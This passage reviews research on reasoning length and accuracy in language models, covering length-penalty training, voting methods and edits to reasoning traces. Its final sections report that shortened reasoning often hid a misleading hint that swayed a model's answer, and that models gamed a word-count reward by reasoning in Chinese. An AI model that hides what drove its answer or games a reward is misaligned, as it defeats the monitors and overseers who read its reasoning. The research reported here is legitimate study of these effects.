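The distilled model solved 52 of the 90 competition problems with its shortest thinking and 20 with its longest, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Four larger models, with 32 to 670 billion parameters, also solved more problems with their shortest thinking than with their longest.

The larger models also used more tokens on harder questions. Hassid and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. On the easiest third of mathematics questions, a distilled 32-billion-parameter model's right answers averaged 4,900 tokens and its wrong answers 13,700, a gap of 8,800. On the hardest third, the averages were 14,400 and 15,800, a gap of 1,400. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, none of the four larger models gave wrong answers that were longer on average than its right ones. Each third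 still mixes different questions, so these averages are weaker evidence than the comparison of the shortest and longest answers to the same question.

The researchers used this pattern to choose answers. The model starts several responses to a question at once, stops them all when the first three finish thinking, and takes a majority vote among those three. With both small models, this beat an ordinary majority vote over all the responses at every thinking-token budget. The method depends only on short responses being right more often, whatever the reason.

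### When the shortest answer isn't the best

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, studied two 1.5-billion-parameter models, the distilled Qwen model and DeepScaleR. They sampled ten responses to each question in GSM8K and MATH, ranked them by length, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest response on MATH and its second shortest on GSM8K. The distilled model did best with its second shortest on MATH and its fourth shortest on GSM8K. Its right answers on GSM8K averaged only 667 tokens, so its shortest responses may have left out necessary steps.

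The fall in accuracy among the longest responses is harder to interpret, because the researchers capped responses at 8,000 tokens. A response that reaches the cap is among the longest and usually wrong. On MATH, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens for both models, so many of them probably reached the cap.

Su and colleagues also report that for about 10% of questions, the distilled model's second-longest response was right and its longest was wrong. They take this as a sign that excessive reasoning turns correct answers into wrong ones. But a model that is right 90% of the time regardless of length would show the same pattern on 9% of questions (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The accuracy at each length rank is better evidence of whether longer responses are less often right.

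In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović, Patel and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 50 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and sorted them into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. With about ten responses in a group, accuracy can easily be off by 14 points, so some of these peaks are probably noise. The average over all 30 problems is more reliable, and it shows the same trend.

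A second test used multiplication, where problems of the same size need about the same amount of work. DeepSeek-R1 was always right when both numbers had up to six digits and almost always wrong when they had more than twelve, regardless of response length. With seven to eleven digits, accuracy again rose and then fell as responses got longer.

### Questions the model sometimes solves

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found the same division in small models. They sampled 64 responses to each question in GSM8K and MATH-500 from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Length was clearly related to accuracy only on partially solvable questions, which the model got right in more than 25% but no more than 75% of its attempts. Accuracy on these questions was highest when a response was about as long as the average right answer to that question, or slightly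 shorter, and fell when responses were much shorter or longer. Two small Gemma models and a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed broadly the same pattern, though less consistently.

This result is partly arithmetic, because the models got most of their "easy" GSM8K questions right in all 64 attempts: 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 94% for the 8-billion-parameter model, each on its own set of easy questions. Accuracy on such a question is 100% at every length, so length can't predict whether an answer is right. The finding does show that an average over a whole benchmark hides where length matters, because most questions in an easy benchmark contribute nothing to the relationship between length and accuracy.

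The peak could also arise because some attempts give up early and others get stuck, rather than because there is an ideal amount of reasoning. Suppose 32 of 64 responses to a question are right, and all 32 have between 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. Of the 32 wrong responses, 8 are shorter, 8 fall in the same range and 16 are longer. Accuracy is then 80% within the range and zero outside it, but an attempt that has gone wrong would not necessarily succeed if it used 4,000 tokens.

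### Whether long reasoning causes mistakes or follows from them

Longer responses to the same question are more often wrong, and there are two main possible explanations. Long reasoning may cause errors, because each extra step gives the model another chance to make a mistake or abandon a right answer. Alternatively, the model may reason for longer because it has run into difficulty or made an early mistake, and keeps trying to repair a failing attempt. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that both happen in DeepSeek-R1.

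Lengths and scores alone can't show whether the extra length causes the errors, because two models can produce the same lengths and scores for different reasons. One hypothetical model misreads a problem in 40% of its attempts. When it reads the problem correctly, it answers correctly after 3,000 tokens. When it misreads the problem, it runs into contradictions, spends another 5,000 tokens on them and answers wrongly. A second hypothetical model always has the right answer after 3,000 tokens, but in 40% of its attempts it keeps checking for another 5,000 and changes to a wrong answer.

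Both models answer correctly in 60% of attempts, always using 3,000 tokens, and incorrectly in the other 40%, always using 8,000. Stopping every attempt at 3,000 tokens would raise the second model's accuracy to 100%, but for the first model it would only save tokens, and accuracy would stay at 60%.

Adjusting statistically for difficulty doesn't solve this problem. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that length still predicted correctness after they accounted for problem difficulty and GRPO's length bias. But the first imaginary model misreads the same problem in only some attempts, so a measure of the problem's difficulty can't capture the model's mistakes.

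The content of the responses is more informative. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model reached the correct answer and then continued reasoning to a wrong one, as the second imaginary model does. Accuracy would be higher if each response stopped the first time it reached the correct answer. That gain overstates what earlier stopping could achieve, because the rule requires knowing the answer in advance and because a model that switches between several answers will sometimes reach the right one by luck.

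Other evidence supports the view that difficulty leads to longer responses. Su and colleagues looked at MATH questions that DeepScaleR got right in all ten attempts. Its responses averaged 1,691 tokens on questions the distilled model also always got right, and 2,833 tokens on those it didn't. Failed attempts can't explain the difference, because DeepScaleR had none on these questions. The second group of questions was probably harder, and DeepScaleR wrote more to solve them.

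Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, paired a short and a long response by the same model to the same question, with the long one at least 1.5 times as long. They kept only pairs in which both responses followed the same plan, as judged by a language model with the numbers hidden. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 before they required matching plans and about zero afterward. Across 13 reasoning models on MATH-500, the longer response was right only 0.5 percentage points less often than the shorter one. For R1-distilled models, it was right 1.9 points more often.

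Spelling out a plan at greater length therefore seems to do little harm. But comparing only responses that follow the same plan misses any harm that long reasoning does by leading the model to change its plan. If a model drops a sound approach after 5,000 tokens and tries a worse one, its response no longer matches a short one that kept to the sound approach, so the comparison leaves out that pair.

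Length may also be a proxy for another feature of a response. Hassid and colleagues counted backtracking words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and found more of them in the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's wrong responses than in its right responses of similar length. Among responses with 5,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens, wrong ones averaged 166 such words and right ones 88. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) similarly reports that the share of failed steps predicts correctness better than length does. Experiments that edit the reasoning can test such explanations more directly.

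### Choosing short answers and training for them

Even if shorter responses to the same question were reliably more often right, that wouldn't show that training a model to write less makes it reason better. Picking the shortest of 20 responses favours the attempts that happened to go smoothly, but doesn't change the model. Training for brevity changes all the attempts, including those that would have been long because the model had difficulty with the question. If those become short without becoming right, a short response is no longer a sign of a correct answer.

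Hassid and colleagues had QwQ-32B write ten solutions to each of 1,000 questions, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the shortest, the longest or a random solution to each. On the competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 57.9% accuracy when trained on the shortest solutions and 56.3% when trained on random ones. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 18.0% with the shortest solutions, 18.2% with random ones and 16.8% with the longest. Training on the shortest solutions shortened the smaller model's thinking by about 6% but did not improve its accuracy.

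The gain at 32 billion parameters may not come from brevity either. The researchers chose solutions by length, not correctness. Since short solutions are more often right, the short set probably contained more right answers.

Su and colleagues trained their two small models to prefer the shorter of two responses to each question, whether or not it was right. Average length fell by 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated without a clear gain. Most of the reduction came from wrong responses, though right ones also became 10% to 25% shorter. Accuracy should have risen if making responses shorter were enough to make them right.

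The Qwen3 experiments show that training a model to give shorter responses can lower its accuracy, even if its shorter responses did better before training. Before training, the best length for a response to a partially solvable question was slightly shorter than average. He et al. then trained the same models with a flat length penalty. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses shortened gradually and then collapsed after about 35 steps, and its accuracy dropped. The 4-billion-parameter model's responses shortened at first but later grew again, because its wrong answers stayed long while its right ones kept shrinking. A growing share of its responses had no readable final answer.

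The researchers' own method, CARE, ranks 16 rollouts for each question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward favours short responses to that question if the shorter half is more accurate, and long responses if the longer half is. Length doesn't affect the reward when the two halves are equally accurate, as they always are if every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, with the mean number of tokens in brackets.

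| Model | Untrained | GRPO | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1% (11,586) | 41.2% (9,049) | 43.8% (8,154) |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7% (11,078) | 54.8% (7,767) | 57.4% (6,907) |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% (11,200) | 58.6% (8,371) | 59.6% (7,707) |

CARE was 1.0 to 2.6 points more accurate than plain GRPO and used 8% to 11% fewer tokens. Most of the drop in length relative to the untrained models also occurred with plain GRPO, which had the same 6,144-token training cap.

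These gains are the best sign here that differences in length between responses to the same question can be useful in training. But 16 rollouts give only a rough idea of which length works better. When CARE favoured short or long responses to a question, recalculating the preference from eight of the same 16 rollouts gave the same result only about three quarters of the time. A control run that favoured short or long responses at random would help show whether CARE's gains come from choosing the right length or from some other effect of the added reward.

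## Experiments that change length and test the reasoning

Comparing a model's own short and long responses can't show how training for a different length would affect accuracy. Training the same model to several lengths and measuring accuracy at each tests this more directly. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota did this with three models: a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base.

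For each model and type of task, the runs differed only in how they treated length. They used the same problems, the same number of steps and a 16,000-token cap, which fewer than 10% of responses exceeded at the start. With the distilled model, the researchers varied the strength of Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP and DRPO. DRPO leaves the reward unchanged and gives shorter correct answers more weight in the loss. With the other two models, they varied only the strength of ALP. They also trained each model without a length penalty, with the loss averaged over tokens, as in DAPO.

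### Accuracy at each trained length

The distilled model's accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. This happened on all four mathematics tests, under all three methods, and on two programming tests. Qwen3-4B-Base showed the pattern most clearly on AIME 2024. Its best version with ALP scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% at more than 12,000.

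The researchers sampled 64 responses to each of the 30 problems, so the gap is about 100 correct answers out of 1,920. That is too large to be explained by sampling, but another training run or another set of 30 problems could give a different gap. The comparison also slightly favours the penalty, because 24.7% is the best result from several settings, picked by their scores on this same test.

There were exceptions. Qwen3-1.7B had only a mild peak among its ALP runs, and the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat that peak. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length across the whole range for two models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that AIME 2025 is so hard that even the models' longest responses were too short for accuracy to start falling.

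That explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-4B-Base very well. Its long responses scored about as high on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024, so the newer test was not clearly harder for them. The best length may depend a good deal on which 30 problems a test contains.

Two checks on the distilled model rule out simpler explanations. Runs with strong penalties still did worse when every run had the same computing time, even though shorter responses allowed them more training steps. Accuracy also still dropped at long lengths when the test limit was higher. Nearly as many responses ran over 64,000 tokens as over 32,000, and a response still going past 64,000 is probably stuck in a loop. Some of the lost accuracy at long lengths may therefore come from loops, which a higher limit can't fix.

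A length penalty changes which responses training reinforces as well as how long they are, so the penalty itself, rather than the shorter responses, could explain the low accuracy of the shortest models. This is less likely for the distilled model, because three quite different methods produced similar curves.

Length also fell for a purely technical reason in some preliminary runs. When the researchers made several updates from each batch of responses, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses became shorter and its scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 fell. With one update per batch, length rose and scores stayed stable. In the unstable runs, the generation and training software computed increasingly different probabilities for the same tokens.

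Another method, GFPO, samples 16 responses and trains on the eight shortest. Over the full run, responses grew longer than they did without GFPO. The logged average length fell early in training only because it covered just the eight responses that were kept. Nohara and colleagues suspect that discarding long responses also discards the long wrong ones, which training would otherwise discourage. QLPO, described in an earlier section, deliberately keeps long wrong answers and did shorten responses, which supports this explanation.

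### The most common answer

The accuracies above are sample accuracies, the probability that one sampled response is correct. Nohara and colleagues also measured mode accuracy, the share of problems on which the most frequently sampled answer is correct. Where sample accuracy levelled off or fell at long training lengths, mode accuracy usually kept rising, but individual responses differed from the most frequent answer more often.

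The researchers use the term "mode leakage" for the average share of responses that don't give the most common answer. On MATH-500, it rose steadily with length for Qwen3-4B-Base. For the other two models, it was lowest near the length with the best sample accuracy and higher at shorter and longer lengths. Very short responses varied because the model had not settled on an answer. Very long responses also varied, but their most common answer was usually right.

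An invented example shows how the two accuracies can conflict. Two policies each answer two questions ten times. On question 2, the short policy gives the same wrong answer in all seven of its wrong responses, while the long policy never gives the same wrong answer twice.

| Policy | Right on question 1 | Right on question 2 | Sample accuracy | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
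| Short | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Long | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 55% | 100% | 45% |

The short policy is slightly better for someone who asks each question once, but the long policy is better for someone who can ask several times and take a majority vote. If responses are independent and the long policy's errors never match, a vote among three responses, with ties broken at random, is right about 68% of the time with the long policy and 60% with the short one. Using the saved tokens for extra votes wouldn't help the short policy, because more votes make its shared wrong answer more likely to win the vote on question 2.

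It is harder to say which policy reasons better. The short policy's seven identical errors suggest that it misunderstands question 2, while the long policy's five different errors look more like slips in an approach that can work. If so, the long policy reasons better but less reliably. But mode accuracy can overstate how well a policy reasons, because a policy with two right answers and eight different wrong ones would also get full credit for a question, and few people would trust its reasoning.

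### Why longer reasoning can scatter answers

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) proposed that scatter explains the peak. They took three distilled models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and, each time a model was about to stop thinking, blocked the stop and added the word "Wait". In one series, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as thinking grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. They also measured the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, which became more varied as thinking continued.

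They explain this with a simplified model in which answers lie along a line. The policy's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ_π², the reward is a bell curve around the right answer with variance σ_r², and the centres are a distance d apart. With S = σ_π² + σ_r², the expected reward is:

E[r] = exp(−d²/2S) / √(2πS)

This is highest when S = d². If d = 3 and σ_r = 1, spreading out the answers helps until σ_π² reaches 8 and hurts after that. If the policy is already centred on the right answer, any extra spread hurts. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains from longer thinking are an illusion, because the policy hits the right answer more often only by spreading out its answers.

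The formula is at best an analogy, because answers to mathematics problems don't lie on a line where near misses earn partial credit. It also holds the policy's centre fixed, whereas Nohara and colleagues found that the centre moved, with the most common answer being correct on more problems as trained length increased. At least in their runs, then, the gains did not come only from wider guessing. Adding "Wait" when a model is ready to stop is also a different intervention from training it to write more.

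More reasoning can also make a model's errors less scattered. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the thinking mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

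This doesn't contradict the results on trained length, because Althoubi compared thinking with no thinking and looked only at wrong answers. But it weakens the assumption that a vote will cancel a long-thinking model's errors. If the long policy in the example had made the same mistake five times on question 2, the vote would have been a tie.

### Abandoned attempts

A response may be long because the solution needs many steps or because the model tried several things that failed. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues tried to tell these apart. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each response into a diagram of its steps and mark the ones that belonged to failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps it marked.

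The failed-step fraction is the share of a response's steps that belong to attempts the model gave up on, whether or not those steps were wrong. A 20-step response with eight steps in such attempts has a fraction of 0.4, while a 40-step response with four has a fraction of 0.1, so the shorter response has the higher fraction. A response that goes straight to a wrong answer has a fraction of zero.

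The researchers sampled 16 responses per question from ten models, including two with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond. Among responses to the same question, those with a lower failed-step fraction tended to be more accurate for every model on both tests. Shorter responses also tended to be more accurate for most models, but less consistently. On the mathematics questions, nearly all the models were also more accurate when the shortest path from problem to answer in the diagram had more steps. Good responses therefore seem to have few abandoned attempts, but not necessarily few steps.

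Feng and colleagues then used each measure to choose one response out of 64. On AIME 2025, choosing the response with the lowest failed-step fraction improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice, while choosing the shortest response usually helped less. They call this causal evidence, but choosing among responses in this way shows only that a measure predicts correctness.

In a repeat on older competition problems, choosing the shortest response from the Qwen models gave zero accuracy. The researchers suspect that the models had seen these problems in training. But models that had memorized the problems should give some short correct answers, so a fault such as empty or broken responses seems at least as likely.

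*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) weights each vote by the chance that a response of that length is right. This method beat all the other voting methods in the paper's comparison. Althoubi, however, found that none of seven ways to weight votes by confidence reliably beat a plain majority across 280 combinations of method, model and test.

### Editing the reasoning

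Editing a response is a better way to test whether abandoned attempts cause errors. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b and cut each one off after a failed attempt. The model then continued each response eight times with the failed attempt left in, eight times with it deleted, and eight times with it replaced by a short summary. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

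| Model | Attempt edited | Kept | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed attempt helped in every case, so a failed attempt can mislead a model even after the model abandons it. The summaries help to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. With DeepSeek-R1, a summary worked almost as well as deletion, so most of the harm came from the full text of the attempt. With gpt-oss-120b's first failed attempts, a summary barely helped, so even a short reminder of the failed idea seems to have been enough to mislead the model.

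But every edited response had ended in a wrong answer, so its failed attempts were more likely to be harmful. In a response that ends correctly, a failed attempt may have ruled out a tempting mistake. *AhaPro* (2026) includes the comparison with attempts that were going well, using picture puzzles and two larger Qwen models. When the researchers removed earlier reasoning from attempts that had gone wrong, the two models kept their wrong answer 32 and 39 percentage points less often, but found the right one only slightly more often. When they removed it from attempts that had been going well, the models made more errors.

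Both of Feng and colleagues' edited models are also far larger than the small models in question. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) tested deletion on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model. As soon as the model finished an attempt, the software replaced it with a summary of its outcome. Performance on mathematics fell by an average of 8.76% relative to keeping everything. The summaries sometimes left out the main point of an attempt, which the model then could not recover.

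Removing unused steps can also make little difference. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, took finished responses, deleted every step that didn't lead towards the answer, and had the models write the final answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and test, accuracy changed by no more than half a point. This is a weaker intervention than Feng and colleagues', because the rest of the reasoning was already written, and a dead end may do its damage by affecting the steps the model tries next.

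Some reasoning failures are also more closely tied to wrong answers than others. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked what Qwen3-8B had established at each step of logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning problems, and compared responses of similar length on the same task. The odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high if a response drew a conclusion that its earlier results didn't permit, but only 1.07 times as high if it abandoned an approach that could still have worked.

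Abandoning a workable approach still used many tokens. In the median case, the model used 21% of the response's tokens elsewhere before returning to the approach, if it returned at all. Removing such detours could therefore make responses shorter without making them more accurate. The finding about accuracy is less certain, because expert annotators agreed with only 32% of the method's flags for abandoning or neglecting a workable line of reasoning, compared with 78% of its flags for unsupported conclusions. Mislabelled steps would push the first ratio towards 1.

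### Whether the reasoning still explains the answer

People also read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether shortening the reasoning makes it less useful for this. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition mathematics with three methods mentioned earlier: ThinkPrune, here with one fixed cap; L1, here with a penalty for any departure from a stated length; and the group length penalty (GLP) from Kimi k1.5. They used three target lengths for L1, giving 15 training settings in all.

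To measure faithfulness, they showed other language models a case and the trained model's answer to it, such as whether a patient has diabetes. These predictors then had to guess the trained model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its reasoning on the first case. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provided:

score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

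For the untrained Olmo model, the reasoning raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the possible improvement. The table gives this score and the trained models' accuracy for some of the settings. Consistency is how often a model gives its most common answer when asked about the same case ten times.

| Model | Training | Reasoning tokens, MATH-500 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux | Faithfulness | Consistency |
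|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 5,497 | 89% | 87% | 32.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | ThinkPrune | 1,061 | 93% | 86% | 29.0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | GLP | 893 | 90% | 85% | 23.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | L1, 512 tokens | 436 | 69% | 79% | 24.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 4,406 | 92% | 89% | 29.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkPrune | 1,781 | 91% | 86% | 29.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | GLP | 855 | 91% | 87% | 33.1% | 90.9% |
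| Qwen3-8B | L1, 512 tokens | 347 | 68% | 75% | 30.6% | 89.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | None | 5,050 | 92% | 81% | 38.4% | 91.9% |
| Olmo3-7B | ThinkPrune | 3,410 | 93% | 80% | 38.5% | 91.5% |
| Olmo3-7B | GLP | 1,467 | 90% | 77% | 29.7% | 88.8% |
| Olmo3-7B | L1, 512 tokens | 1,231 | 68% | 70% | 21.5% | 84.7% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, more because the trained models gave less consistent answers than because their reasoning left things out. An explanation cannot help a reader predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. Across the settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

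The untrained Olmo model, for instance, predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level. After training with L1 at 1,000 tokens, glucose was still the main factor in its stated reasoning, but its answers followed glucose much less closely. Its consistency on these patients fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its faithfulness score from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Accuracy can also drop without a drop in faithfulness, meaning how well a model explains its decisions. With L1 at 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B lost 24 points on MATH-500, but its faithfulness score didn't fall.

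The study has no run that uses ordinary reinforcement learning without pressure on length, so training on competition mathematics may have caused part of the loss. ThinkPrune is the closest to ordinary training because it only adds a cap on length, and it had little or no effect on faithfulness for two of the three models. This suggests that stronger pressure on length adds to the harm.

Standard fine-tuning can also reduce faithfulness. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-4B on its own correct answers to MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.2%, and responses shrank slightly, from 654 tokens to 641. But of the model's reliance on earlier steps, the share that the solution's logic didn't account for rose from 17.3% to 19.8%, and the share that went into steps leading nowhere rose from 13.3% to 16.8%. Both shares depend on another language model's diagram of the logic,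 but length and accuracy alone would have made the fine-tuned model look better.

### Whether a reader can spot an outside influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran a narrower test of whether another model, reading only the reasoning, could tell that a hint had swayed the answer. Scores run from 0 to 1. When the hint revealed what the user wanted to hear, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its untrained version, even with up to 70% less reasoning. Mentioning the user's views takes only a sentence, so even a short response had room for it.

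However, the heaviest compression, L1 at 512 tokens, lowered the score by more than 0.2 for all three models on medical questions with a misleading remark, such as "most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, its reasoning did not mention the remark in 40% of responses, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion that the model had reached for medical reasons.

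Earlier experiments disagreed about this kind of harm. As Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe them, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found in toy tasks that penalizing reasoning above a set length made the reasoning less revealing. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, although their models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Each study tested one penalty. The newer results suggest both findings could be right, because the harm depended on the type of hint and on how much shorter the reasoning had become than the untrained model's.

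### What better reasoning could mean

These experiments measure different things that people might call better reasoning, and shortening affects them differently.

- A single response may be more reliable. Shortening can help here if responses have grown past the best length, as they had for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, but further shortening lowers accuracy again.
- The most common answer may be right more often. Shortening usually made this worse in Nohara and colleagues' runs, including some in which it made single responses more reliable.
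- The reasoning may contain fewer failed steps. Feng and colleagues measured the failed-step fraction only in finished models, so it remains unclear whether training for brevity lowers it. A penalty could remove dead ends, but it could equally remove useful steps and leave the fraction unchanged.
- The written reasoning may be a more faithful explanation. Shortening usually made it less faithful, with exceptions such as Qwen3-8B under GLP.
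- The improvement may transfer to new tasks. This is where shortening did worst in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study.

The training used only mathematics, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose in three of the 15 settings. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, accuracy fell in all 15, by 1 to 16 points. L1 caused the largest losses, but ThinkPrune and GLP also lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points. DeepScaleR also lost accuracy on science questions after training with a 4,000-token cap.

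Whether ThinkPrune helped Qwen3-4B depended on the test. The model gained 4 points on MATH-500 with less than a fifth as many reasoning tokens, though some of that gain could come from fewer unfinished responses. It lost a point on MMLU-Redux, and its reasoning became a slightly poorer guide to its decisions.
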